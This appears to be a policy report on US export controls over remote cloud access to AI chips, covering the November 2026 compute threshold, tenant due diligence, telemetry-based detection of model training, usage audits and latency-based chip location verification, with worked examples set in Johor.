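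"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning, so a provider cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS says that data centers must perform "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by people in D:5 countries or Macau. The license test depends only on where the customer and its parent are headquartered, but due diligence must go further and check, for example, whether a Chinese lender appoints the customer's directors.

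The rule also covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power provided "to or for" a company. A provider therefore cannot avoid the requirement by renting to a reseller that it knows will pass the capacity on to a Chinese developer. The same should be true of renting to a contractor who runs the developer's training jobs and hands over the finished model.

BIS excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Several of China's largest internet companies depend on such systems abroad, and the exclusion lets them keep renting chips for them. However, an H100 that trains a recommender can also train a language model. The provider has to rely on the tenant's word about how the chips are used unless it can tell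 from usage data.

BIS said in a press release that it did not draft the rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council did, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called unprecedented in his experience, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Some of the rule's wording is unclear, including on how to count toward the threshold.

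### Counting to 12 million in Johor

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A provider can rent out up to 758 H100s without exceeding the threshold. If the chips come in eight-chip servers, the limit is 94 servers. For B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

Suppose the Johor operator has an American parent and could receive its 4,096 chips without a license. It wants to rent some of them to the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Chinese company. If it rents out 700, the total is about 11.1 million and section 744.24 does not require a license. The operator still has to check the sanctions lists, and the older controls on weapons and military uses have no such threshold.

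Six months later, the subsidiary asks for another 100 chips. That would raise the total to about 12.7 million, so the operator would need a license before agreeing. The operator could instead offer 52 chips, which would bring the tenant to 94 full servers.

If the seller had known from the start that the subsidiary would rent 800 chips, the seller would have needed a license for the shipment. The requirement seems to cover all 4,096 chips in the order, not just those 800, because it applies to chips for use in a data center that serves such customers. A plan to rent out 800 chips could therefore delay the whole delivery.

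| Rental from the Johor operator | Aggregate TPP | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s to one Chinese-owned company | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s to the same company | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s each to two unrelated Chinese-owned companies | 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together | Yes, if BIS adds customers together |
| 500 H100s in Johor and 500 at a linked site, to one Chinese-owned company | 15.8 million | Yes |
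| The same, but the two sites are not linked | 7.9 million per site | Apparently not |
| 800 H100s to a Malaysian reseller that serves a Chinese company | 12.7 million | Yes, if the operator has knowledge of the Chinese customer |
| 3,600 H100s to a Chinese online shop, only for its recommender | 57 million | No |

It is unclear whether the two companies with 400 chips each should be counted together, because BIS describes the threshold in different ways. One passage of its explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, and another to computing power for "companies". If each customer had its own allowance, the operator could rent 700 chips to each of five Chinese companies, 3,500 in all, without a license, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access at a data center and advises operators to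 consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A careful provider would add up the computing power rented to all such customers until BIS says otherwise.

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Most large cloud providers run their data centers this way so that they can move a customer's work when one site is full or fails. A provider with ten linked sites in Southeast Asia may therefore have a single allowance of 758 H100s for all of them, while ten separate local companies would each have their own. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be key subjects of public comments.

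### Knowing the tenants

Cloud providers have less time to vet a customer than server sellers do. A buyer of 512 servers negotiates for months, while a cloud customer can open an account online and start work within minutes. A provider with thousands of customers cannot trace who owns each one, and it has little reason to investigate a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. It can do a light check on everyone and a full check on anyone who wants more than, say, 64 chips. It still has to record the apparent nationality of small customers' owners, because many small rentals to Chinese companies can add up to a large one.

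In the light check, the provider verifies the customer's identity by confirming their name, address and means of payment and comparing these with the details of existing accounts. If three accounts share a director or a credit card, the provider should treat them as one customer until it has a good explanation for the overlap.

In the full check, the provider traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, much as a chip seller does, and records the location of each headquarters. The provider also asks what the customer will run, for whom, and why it needs that many chips. For example, a game studio with twelve employees would have to justify a request for 700 H100s.

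Resellers need to be treated differently because they hide the customers the provider needs to count. The contract can forbid resellers to sublet without permission, or allow it if they name every customer above a certain size and collect the same evidence about them. The provider should be able to audit those records and suspend one of a reseller's customers without cutting off the others. Any further resellers in the chain must accept the same terms. If a reseller refuses to name its customers, the provider can decline the business or assume the worst and count all of the reseller's capacity toward the threshold.

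Payment records sometimes reveal ties between companies that ownership papers do not show. If a company in Shenzhen pays a Malaysian tenant's bills, the tenant may be working for that company, or it may just have a Chinese investor, so the provider should ask for the contract between them. Prepayment makes such ties harder to notice, because a tenant that pays for a year in advance leaves one transaction to examine instead of twelve monthly ones.

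Finally, a tenant can change owners mid-contract. Suppose a Malaysian robotics company rents 800 of the Johor chips and a Chinese group buys it in August. The chips, staff and work stay the same, but the computing power now goes to a company with a Chinese parent and exceeds the threshold. The operator needs a contract that requires tenants to report such a sale before it closes and lets the operator cut the rental to 752 chips if BIS has not granted a license in time. The operator should also recheck large tenants at least once a year, because a company that wants to conceal its new owner will not report the sale.

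The provider's software can enforce the limit. Cloud systems already set quotas to stop one customer from taking all the machines. The Johor operator could put every tenant with a Chinese parent under a shared quota of 94 servers that only its compliance staff can raise. The quota would prevent accidental violations, such as an automatic expansion overnight, but it would not catch a tenant that the operator had wrongly classed as Malaysian.

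### Remote users of H200s in China

The January 2026 policy on H200-class chips requires a buyer in China to screen its remote users with "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures (Federal Register, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that industry, Congress and the executive branch disagree over whether the policy's conditions are too weak or so strict that sales are practically impossible.

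These conditions apply to any number of chips. A licensed data center in Shanghai may not let a military institute use even one of its H200s, whereas section 744.24 does not cover the first 758 chips in Johor, Malaysia. But American officials have little freedom to verify the Shanghai operator's checks, so the stricter condition may well prevent less barred use there than the looser one does in Johor.

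### The customer identification proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of those customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control an account. Providers would have had to keep a written program for these checks, certify it to the department each year and make sure that their foreign resellers ran one too. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with serious cyberattacks.

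The proposal relied on emergency powers rather than the EAR, so the 2009 opinion did not block it. The department took comments until April 2024, and the proposal then stalled. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the duty to report AI training. Trump himself had signed the order behind the identity checks at the end of his first term, in January 2021.

If the proposal had taken effect, it would have helped most with American providers and their resellers. In the rental that The Wall Street Journal reported, a provider that was American or resold an American service would have had to find out who was behind the local company. An independent Malaysian operator would have had no such duty. The proposal was also about collecting information, so it would not have stopped a provider from serving a properly identified Chinese customer. Section 744.24 restricts the customer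 but does not prescribe a standard way to identify it, so the two rules would work better together.

### The Remote Access Security Act

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group allied with the think tank FDD, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a license when a Chinese company trained a model on controlled chips through the cloud. Five months later, BIS required one anyway by regulating the transfer of the chips. This approach works well enough for new shipments, but it is more open to dispute when an operator signs a new tenant for chips that have been in Johor for two years, because BIS then has to treat the rental as a transfer even though the chips have not moved or changed owners.

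The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS could then regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over a network without having to find an export or a transfer. BIS could license the service itself, set a different threshold for each kind of use, and act against a provider without establishing how the provider got its chips.

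The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Li wrote in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that geography no longer limited US export controls, but this was premature because the Senate had not passed the bill. On December 4, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as forthcoming legislation.

The bill matters most for chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Virginia. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer that cannot rent 800 chips in Johor without a license could rent them from an American data center instead. American authorities can at least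 search and subpoena such a provider, but the export rules do not yet set a threshold for it to monitor.

### Providers that already have Chinese tenants

Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, 2026, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A pending application does not count, so a provider that applies in December and is still waiting in late February will have missed the deadline. The stated penalty is mild because a provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which could affect its future chip deliveries but not the chips it already has.

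The rule is already affecting business. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips (Nanos and colleagues). These sales could create a new diversion risk, since a hurried seller may not check the buyer closely, and a sale within Malaysia now generally needs its own license. Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, warned investors on the day the rule took effect that it could disrupt some of the company's data center plans abroad (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

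Lawyers also disagree with BIS about whether the earlier rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about past data center projects in which Chinese companies had remote access. The dispute will probably depend on the word "for." Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains that the headquarters test covers chips destined "to or for" a Chinese company. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 chips to fulfill a contract with a Beijing developer, an official could argue that the chips were always "for" the developer.

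The operators have the stronger argument. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was outside the EAR, and the new rule calls the data center control an "extension of existing controls", which would hardly be necessary if those controls already covered rentals. The broad reading would also make the new threshold almost pointless, because an operator would have needed a license for 700 dedicated chips as well as for 800. That reading is more persuasive if the Chinese company did more than rent, for instance by choosing the servers, paying for them in advance and sending its own engineers to run them. An operator in that position should take legal advice before describing the arrangement in a license application.

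BIS's May 2026 relief for "bona fide" data center operators concerned only the effects of that month's guidance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The relief therefore does not settle the question.

### What remains outside the control

A Chinese company can still do a lot with 758 H100s. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 in about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. 700 H100s would provide that many hours in about five and a half months, for $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The largest models now take far more computing. 700 H100s would have to run at full speed for more than four and a half years to reach the 10^26 operations that BIS used as a marker in the AI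 Diffusion Rule. So the threshold keeps a single site from training a frontier model, but still allows it to train useful smaller models and run finished ones.

The threshold is based on the number of chips a tenant has at a given moment, regardless of how long the tenant keeps them. A company that rents 700 chips for two years gets far more computing than one that rents 800 for a month, but the provider needs a license only for the second. BIS could fix this by also counting chip-hours.

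BIS could also ask providers to report Chinese tenants who stay below the limit. Two unrelated providers with separate networks do not know about each other's customers, and neither has to add the other's chips to its own total. If providers filed these reports, BIS could see when one parent company was renting from many of them at once. Splitting a training run between distant sites is slow and technically difficult, so this gap matters less for training the biggest models than for running many smaller jobs.

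The rule is less clear about models that a company offers through an interface. Suppose an American company runs its own model on the Johor chips, and a Chinese company buys enough answers to keep 800 of the chips busy all day. The American company would say that it sells answers and that its customer has no access to the chips. BIS could reply that this is "indirect access". The distinction between selling answers and renting out chips matters because a customer can use a strong model's answers to train a weaker one, but cannot use the interface to train a model of its own design from scratch. Some developers refuse such customers under their own policies. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese ones in September 2025.

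In the reverse case, a Malaysian company downloads a Chinese model with public weights and runs it on 2,000 H100s for Malaysian customers. The control does not appear to cover this, since the computing power does not go to a Chinese company, even though the model's developer gains users. If the developer itself rented the same chips to serve the same customers, the provider would need a license.

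All of this assumes that the provider intends to comply. BIS depends on an independent operator in Southeast Asia to count its own Chinese tenants and report itself when they exceed the limit. Being added to the Entity List is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy newer chips next year, but much less of one to a company that already has all the H100s it wants and a Chinese tenant willing to pay well for them until they wear out.

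## Using telemetry to see what rented chips are doing

Telemetry is the data that chips, servers and cloud systems report about their own state and use. It is available throughout a tenant's stay, whereas ownership papers describe the tenant on the day it signs the contract. Telemetry cannot show who owns a company, but it shows how many chips a tenant is using and often whether the work resembles what the tenant said it would do.

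### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Cloud providers already collect most of this data to bill customers and find broken machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers keep, based on conversations and providers' privacy policies. Providers held customer details, billing records, and power and network readings for whole clusters. Some also recorded the load on individual chips. Providers did not collect customers' code or training data.

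| Signal | Compliance question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, payments, login addresses and times | Is the tenant acting for someone else? | A tenant can falsify much of it |
| Chips reserved and hours billed | How much computing power does the tenant have? | One customer may hold several accounts |
| Power draw | Is the tenant training a model or serving users? | Some lawful work has the same rhythm as training |
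| Processor and memory load | Is it training or serving, and perhaps what kind of model is it? | Readings vary with the chip, the model and the input |
| Traffic between servers | Are the chips working on one big job or many small ones? | Encryption hides the content, though not the volume |

The number of reserved chips is enough to apply the TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule. Heim and colleagues considered billing records difficult or impossible for customers to alter. If a tenant has 800 H100s, the Johor operator can see that in its billing system, and analyzing power draw will not make the count more certain. The other signals are useful for checking what the tenant says about itself.

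Suppose a Malaysian company rents 800 H100s, housed in 100 servers, and says it will use them to answer customers' questions for a group of local banks. Use should drop overnight, and much of the traffic should run between the servers and the banks. If all 100 servers work at full load through the night and exchange data mostly with one another, the company is probably training a model. That is legal for a Malaysian company, so the operator has not found a violation. But the company's description was wrong or is out of date, so the operator has good reason to ask who the model is for.

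Telemetry is least helpful with that last question. Login times won't separate Malaysian users from Chinese ones, because Kuala Lumpur and Beijing are in the same time zone. Coordination between accounts is a better clue. If two tenants with different owners always start and stop together, and their servers exchange large volumes of data, they are probably running one job and should count as one customer.

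Collecting detailed telemetry from a working cluster is practical. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses per-second readings from a large academic AI cluster, matched with the scheduler's record of which job had which chip. The study was designed to measure wasted energy, but a compliance officer would need much the same data.

### How training differs from serving users

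A model that serves users takes in a request and computes an answer piece by piece. Requests arrive irregularly, so the load on the chips varies with demand. In training, the chips run a batch of examples forward through the model, work backward to find how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as serving for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

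The chips in a large training run also have to combine their results in every round. They all compute at high power and then wait for one another at the same time, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this cycle using published measurements. In the simulation, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each round, and power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. Engineers have to plan power supplies for these simultaneous peaks. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of power capacity to spare, while serving models left about 21%.

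Training also sends heavy, regular traffic between servers, while serving involves more exchanges with outside users. Based on this difference, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely within the group but have only a low-bandwidth connection to everything else. The connection would have enough bandwidth for text answers but not for the updates that a large training run has to share. A provider could offer this arrangement to tenants who say they only serve users, and would then not need to detect large-scale training, because the chips could not take part in it efficiently.

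*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model writes many answers and learns from the better ones, so a training run contains long stretches that look like serving. *Minos* (2026), a study of workloads on scientific computing clusters, found that larger inputs could also change a program's readings enough to move it into a different class.

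### Experiments with counters and power meters

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much a provider could learn from nine basic readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs of training, serving and non-AI work on nine chip models. Their classifier, which combined the votes of many decision trees, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It identified 98.9% of training correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

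They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. Against disguises it had not seen before, it was right 95.2% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier, so a provider should keep its classifier secret and retrain it often. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, with detection of at least 99.6%, which is encouraging because large rentals matter most. But the experiment used machines with no more than eight chips, far fewer than the Johor tenant's 800.

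In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector sorted these into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They made another 680 recordings of training disguised as serving. The detector caught at least 99% of three kinds of disguise it had not seen, but only 48% to 88% of the fourth, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with ordinary serving. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98%.

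The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A tenant that loses half its training speed must pay for twice as many chip-hours, so even an imperfect detector makes cheating more expensive.

A meter on the power supply of a whole building is easier to install than thousands of probes, but it mixes the signals from every chip. Kimpson and colleagues designed a method that follows the once-a-second rhythm of training even when its speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 windows, so a building that did no large-scale training would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers cut the false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days by combining the evidence from successive windows. The most effective disguise they found escaped detection for a day in 13% of runs, but in a small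 real test, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93% more computing.

These results are promising but come from a simulation, and the researchers had to invent the part that represents serving. They also point out that lawful work can have a regular rhythm, such as when a finished model processes a large batch of documents overnight. Someone therefore still has to ask what caused any rhythm the meter detects.

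*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that records what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared serving, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on the 4,096 Johor chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms a day. The true rate could be very different, because this estimate rests on a single alarm. That alarm occurred while the chip was idle, which a provider can check in its own schedule.

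The method depends on an accurate reference recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted kind of work, the alarm is on almost constantly, so the mistake is obvious. If someone trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. The verifier therefore has to control what runs during the recording. Testing the monitor on known training afterward helps, but Kimpson found that it does not expose every corrupted recording.

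None of these experiments has a class for commercial recommender systems, which the November 2026 rule excludes. Detecting training would not show whether the rule excludes a workload, because recommenders need training too. Many recommenders look up entries in very large tables, which puts a heavy load on memory, but some newer ones are built much like language models. Kimpson's approach might suit this problem better than a general classifier. After checking with a Chinese online shop's engineers what was running, the Johor operator could record the shop's recommender and then look for departures from that pattern. The operator would need new recordings whenever the shop changed its software. Kimpson's test also used only one small language model.

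### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a large cloud provider has 10,000 tenants, of whom 20 are breaking the rules. Its detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of lawful tenants:

20 × 0.90 = 18 true alarms

9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

Only 18 of the 218 alarms, or about 8%, are correct, and the detector misses two violators. Most alarms are false even though the detector clears 98% of lawful tenants, because lawful tenants far outnumber violators.

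A classifier's accuracy in an experiment is a poor guide to its accuracy in use, because the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common training is. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, more than 97% of the training alarms were correct, but about 62% of the runs were training. If only 20 of 10,000 tenants were training models, the same error rates would produce about 20 true alarms and 305 false ones. Real providers, however, have many tenants who train models lawfully, so even correct training alarms would be nearly useless on their own. It would be more useful to compare the detected work with what each tenant has declared.

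A provider can also avoid most false alarms by checking fewer tenants. Suppose only 300 of the 10,000 rent more than 64 chips, and all 20 violators are among them. If the provider checked only those 300, the detector would give 18 true alarms and about 6 false ones.

Frequent testing brings back some of the false alarms. If the provider ran the detector every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about a fifth of lawful tenants at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same lawful tenants each time, because their work would keep resembling the forbidden kind. The provider could then investigate once and keep the explanation on file. It should treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not to close an account.

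### What confidential computing hides

Some customers don't want the provider to be able to read their data. Confidential computing protects data and code while the machine is processing them. The processor keeps them in a protected area and encrypts what leaves it. Before sending anything, the customer can use attestation, a cryptographic proof made with a key inside the chip, to confirm that the chip is genuine and in the right mode. A hospital could then rent chips without having to trust the provider's staff.

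Under confidential computing, the provider still knows whose account it is, how many chips the customer has and for how long, and can still measure power draw and the amount of data going in and out. It may lose some of the detailed readings from inside the chip, since these can leak information about the data. Monfared, Ganji, Holcomb and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that tools that prove where a workload came from and keep it isolated do not reveal how it uses the chips, so the provider gains no new insight into the work. Confidential computing therefore hardly affects the chip count that the TPP threshold requires, but it makes it harder to check whether a job is really a recommender.

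Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use protected environments to prove particular facts about their work while keeping the rest secret, which could eventually make it easier to check what rented chips are doing. A Chinese online shop, for example, might prove that its chips run only a program that an auditor has examined. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for testing AI models, in which only code approved by both sides can run. They warn, however, that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. For an operator in Johor in December 2026, this kind of proof is still a proposal.

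### Auditing the usage records

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out how an outside check of usage records might work. The cloud provider would compile its allocation logs and bills, calculate how much computing each customer had used, and report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. They call the idea novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls, and BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors. Their formula is:

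operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. If a tenant in Johor ran 700 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization, the total would be:

989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million × 700 ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

Utilization is the least certain number in the formula, and a provider that cannot measure it has to assume a typical value. The November 2026 rule counts capacity, so an auditor could skip the calculation and look up the largest number of chips each customer, or group of related customers, held at one time.

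The operator could still change its logs before the auditor arrived. One common protection is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate all the later hashes. If the operator sends the newest hash to the auditor every day, the auditor can detect the change because the recalculated hashes won't match the ones already sent. This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

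To make the original readings trustworthy, Rahman and Tajdari propose that the chip send them through a path the operator's software cannot alter, sign them with a key held in hardware, and prove that the monitoring program is the approved version. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) says that readings protected in this way do not yet exist.

An auditor can find large omissions with simpler methods. In an average month, the 4,096 Johor chips provide about 3 million chip-hours. If the operator reports 2.1 million rented hours, the other 900,000 should be idle time, repairs or the operator's own use. Running the chips at full power for those 900,000 chip-hours would use about 630 megawatt-hours, so an auditor could detect a large hidden customer from an electricity bill much too high for the reported rentals.

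Smaller amounts of hidden work are much harder to find this way, because the energy a calculation needs depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings. Kimpson and colleagues measured these differences on A100s. They calculated that, in the worst case, a verifier could not use a power record to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They also showed that at least 41% could be hidden in practice. With much more access, including permission to rerun the declared work under observation, a verifier could lower the limit to 5.9%.

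To catch customers who spread their work over several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as American banks do to detect financial crime. Providers may resist giving competitors the names of their biggest customers.

### Who may see the records, and for how long

A provider's compliance staff need to link usage to named customers, but its sales staff do not. An outside auditor could start with totals and a random sample of accounts, and ask for names and detailed readings only if it found a discrepancy. BIS would need the names of customers above the threshold.

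Readings can be commercially sensitive even without customer data, because they can show a rival when a company started a big training run and how long it lasted. Very detailed power measurements can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of models. Their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so a provider or auditor can discard most of the detail without losing much ability to classify the work.

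Account records can also contain personal data, which Malaysian law protects, and an American request does not automatically override a local duty of confidentiality. The operator should have its tenants agree to audits in the rental contract. It could keep the raw records in Johor and let the auditor examine them there, so only the results leave the country.

The EAR generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years. Avellar and Grunewald note that this duty does not currently cover inventory logs, except for data centers with validated end user status. Storing the telemetry would be cheap, since nine readings a second from each of the 4,096 chips, at four bytes per reading, come to about 13 gigabytes a day, or 23 terabytes in five years.

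Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a device storing all of a server's network traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in at most about ten seconds. They propose keeping random samples instead, but these would be of little use if the servers encrypted their traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data center's links to the outside world, where there is less traffic to handle. This device would miss any secret connection, so someone would still have to inspect the building.

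### Operators that report on themselves

A tenant usually controls only its own software, so a provider can take readings that the tenant cannot easily falsify. An operator that wants to hide a customer can falsify readings much more easily, because it owns the servers, runs the billing system and writes the report. It can replay old readings from lawful work, and a better classifier would not detect this because the false readings would look normal.

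A meter that belongs to the auditor would avoid this problem. The method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two readings a second, which ordinary equipment can easily take. The auditor would have to seal the meter against tampering and make sure that no other power supply or large battery bypassed it or smoothed out the signal. Even then, the meter could show only that someone was probably training a model, not whether the customer was Malaysian or Chinese.

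Providers use telemetry for billing and maintenance, and can also use it to monitor their tenants. Independent meters and signed readings are still at the research stage. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS does not mention usage logs in the due diligence it expects from data centers. A seller that wants an outside audit in Johor therefore has to put it in the sales contract, or BIS has to make it a license condition, before the servers ship, because the operator has little reason to agree once it has all 4,096 chips.

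## Checking remotely where sold chips are

The Johor operator could truck fifty servers to a port and keep listing them in its usage reports. BIS might never notice. Tao Burga of the think tank Institute for Progress explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the agency has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Location verification is any method of confirming that a chip is in or near its declared place. The method with the most support among researchers measures how long the chip takes to answer a message, which puts an upper limit on its distance from the sender.

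### From a reply time to a distance

Suppose BIS makes such a check a condition of the license for the Johor order. It would work like this:

1. The seller registers each chip's identity and its declared site, the hall in Johor.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address in Singapore, sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature. This is attestation, which confidential computing also uses.
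4. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and because the number was new, nobody can have recorded the reply in advance.
5. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signature, and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The formula is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the Singapore server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the server does all the timing. An error of a tenth of a millisecond changes the result by only 10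 km.

The area within 200 km of Singapore includes nearly all of Johor, Singapore itself and several Indonesian islands. A 2-millisecond reply therefore rules out China but does not show which country the chip is in. It also would not reveal a transfer to another company in Johor.

Signals travel faster over radio links and hollow-core fiber, a newer type, than over ordinary fiber. They come close to 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. No signal can exceed that speed, so a careful verifier would allow 150 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time. The 2-millisecond reply then places the chip within 300 km. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and one from Hainan, the Chinese island province almost 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 13. Johor is so far from China that the check can tolerate several milliseconds of ordinary network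 delay.

Part of that delay is the time the chip needs to sign. If signing took 5 milliseconds, a 2-millisecond reply would become a 7-millisecond one, and the distance limit in fiber would grow from 200 to 700 km. The server could subtract the 5 milliseconds, but a chip that signed faster than expected could then pass the check from farther away. The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum described a better solution in 1993. The device first exchanges short messages that take almost no time to compute, then signs a record of the exchange. The server times only the short messages.

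The signature also helps detect fakes. Avellar and Grunewald describe an indictment alleging that three men linked to Super Micro used dummy servers with genuine-looking labels to replace machines already sent to China. A dummy has no key, so it could not have produced a signature.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The time a chip takes to reply gives an upper limit on its distance but no lower limit, because other things can slow the reply. A 30-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a congested network. Traffic between neighboring cities sometimes goes through a distant exchange, and a busy server may be slow to pass a message to its chips. The operator can also delay replies on purpose.

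Repeating the test helps because only the fastest valid reply matters. Suppose a chip in Johor has just a 10% chance of replying within the limit on any one attempt. The chance that it fails 100 attempts in a row is:

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 38,000, so the server would probably clear all 4,096 Johor chips. The calculation assumes the delays are independent. If the operator's internet provider always sends the traffic through Tokyo, every attempt will be slow, and someone will have to change the route or use a different server.

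The server also has to be in the right place. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could still be in China. To rule that out, the reply would have to arrive in under 1.3 milliseconds if the verifier assumed the speed of light in fiber, or under 0.9 if it assumed the speed in a vacuum. With several servers, each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

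### Trials and costs

Engineers have built a prototype for the H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary. The prototype is good evidence that the chip can answer a timed challenge, but it is not good evidence of how accurately a system would locate thousands of chips behind the firewalls of working data centers.

In 2018 Zachary Weinberg and colleagues tested the timing method on a larger scale with ordinary servers. They measured reply times from 2,269 servers belonging to seven commercial proxy services, which help internet users appear to be in another country. The companies claimed to have servers in 222 countries and territories. The researchers found that a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country and another third might not be. So timing can expose false claims about location, although it often leaves the answer open. Unlike a smuggler, the proxy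 companies were probably not trying to defeat the test.

The technology looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would cost under $1 million, and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the prices in Epoch's smuggling cases, $12.5 million would buy 250 to 500 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald take both estimates from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, so the two sources are not independent.

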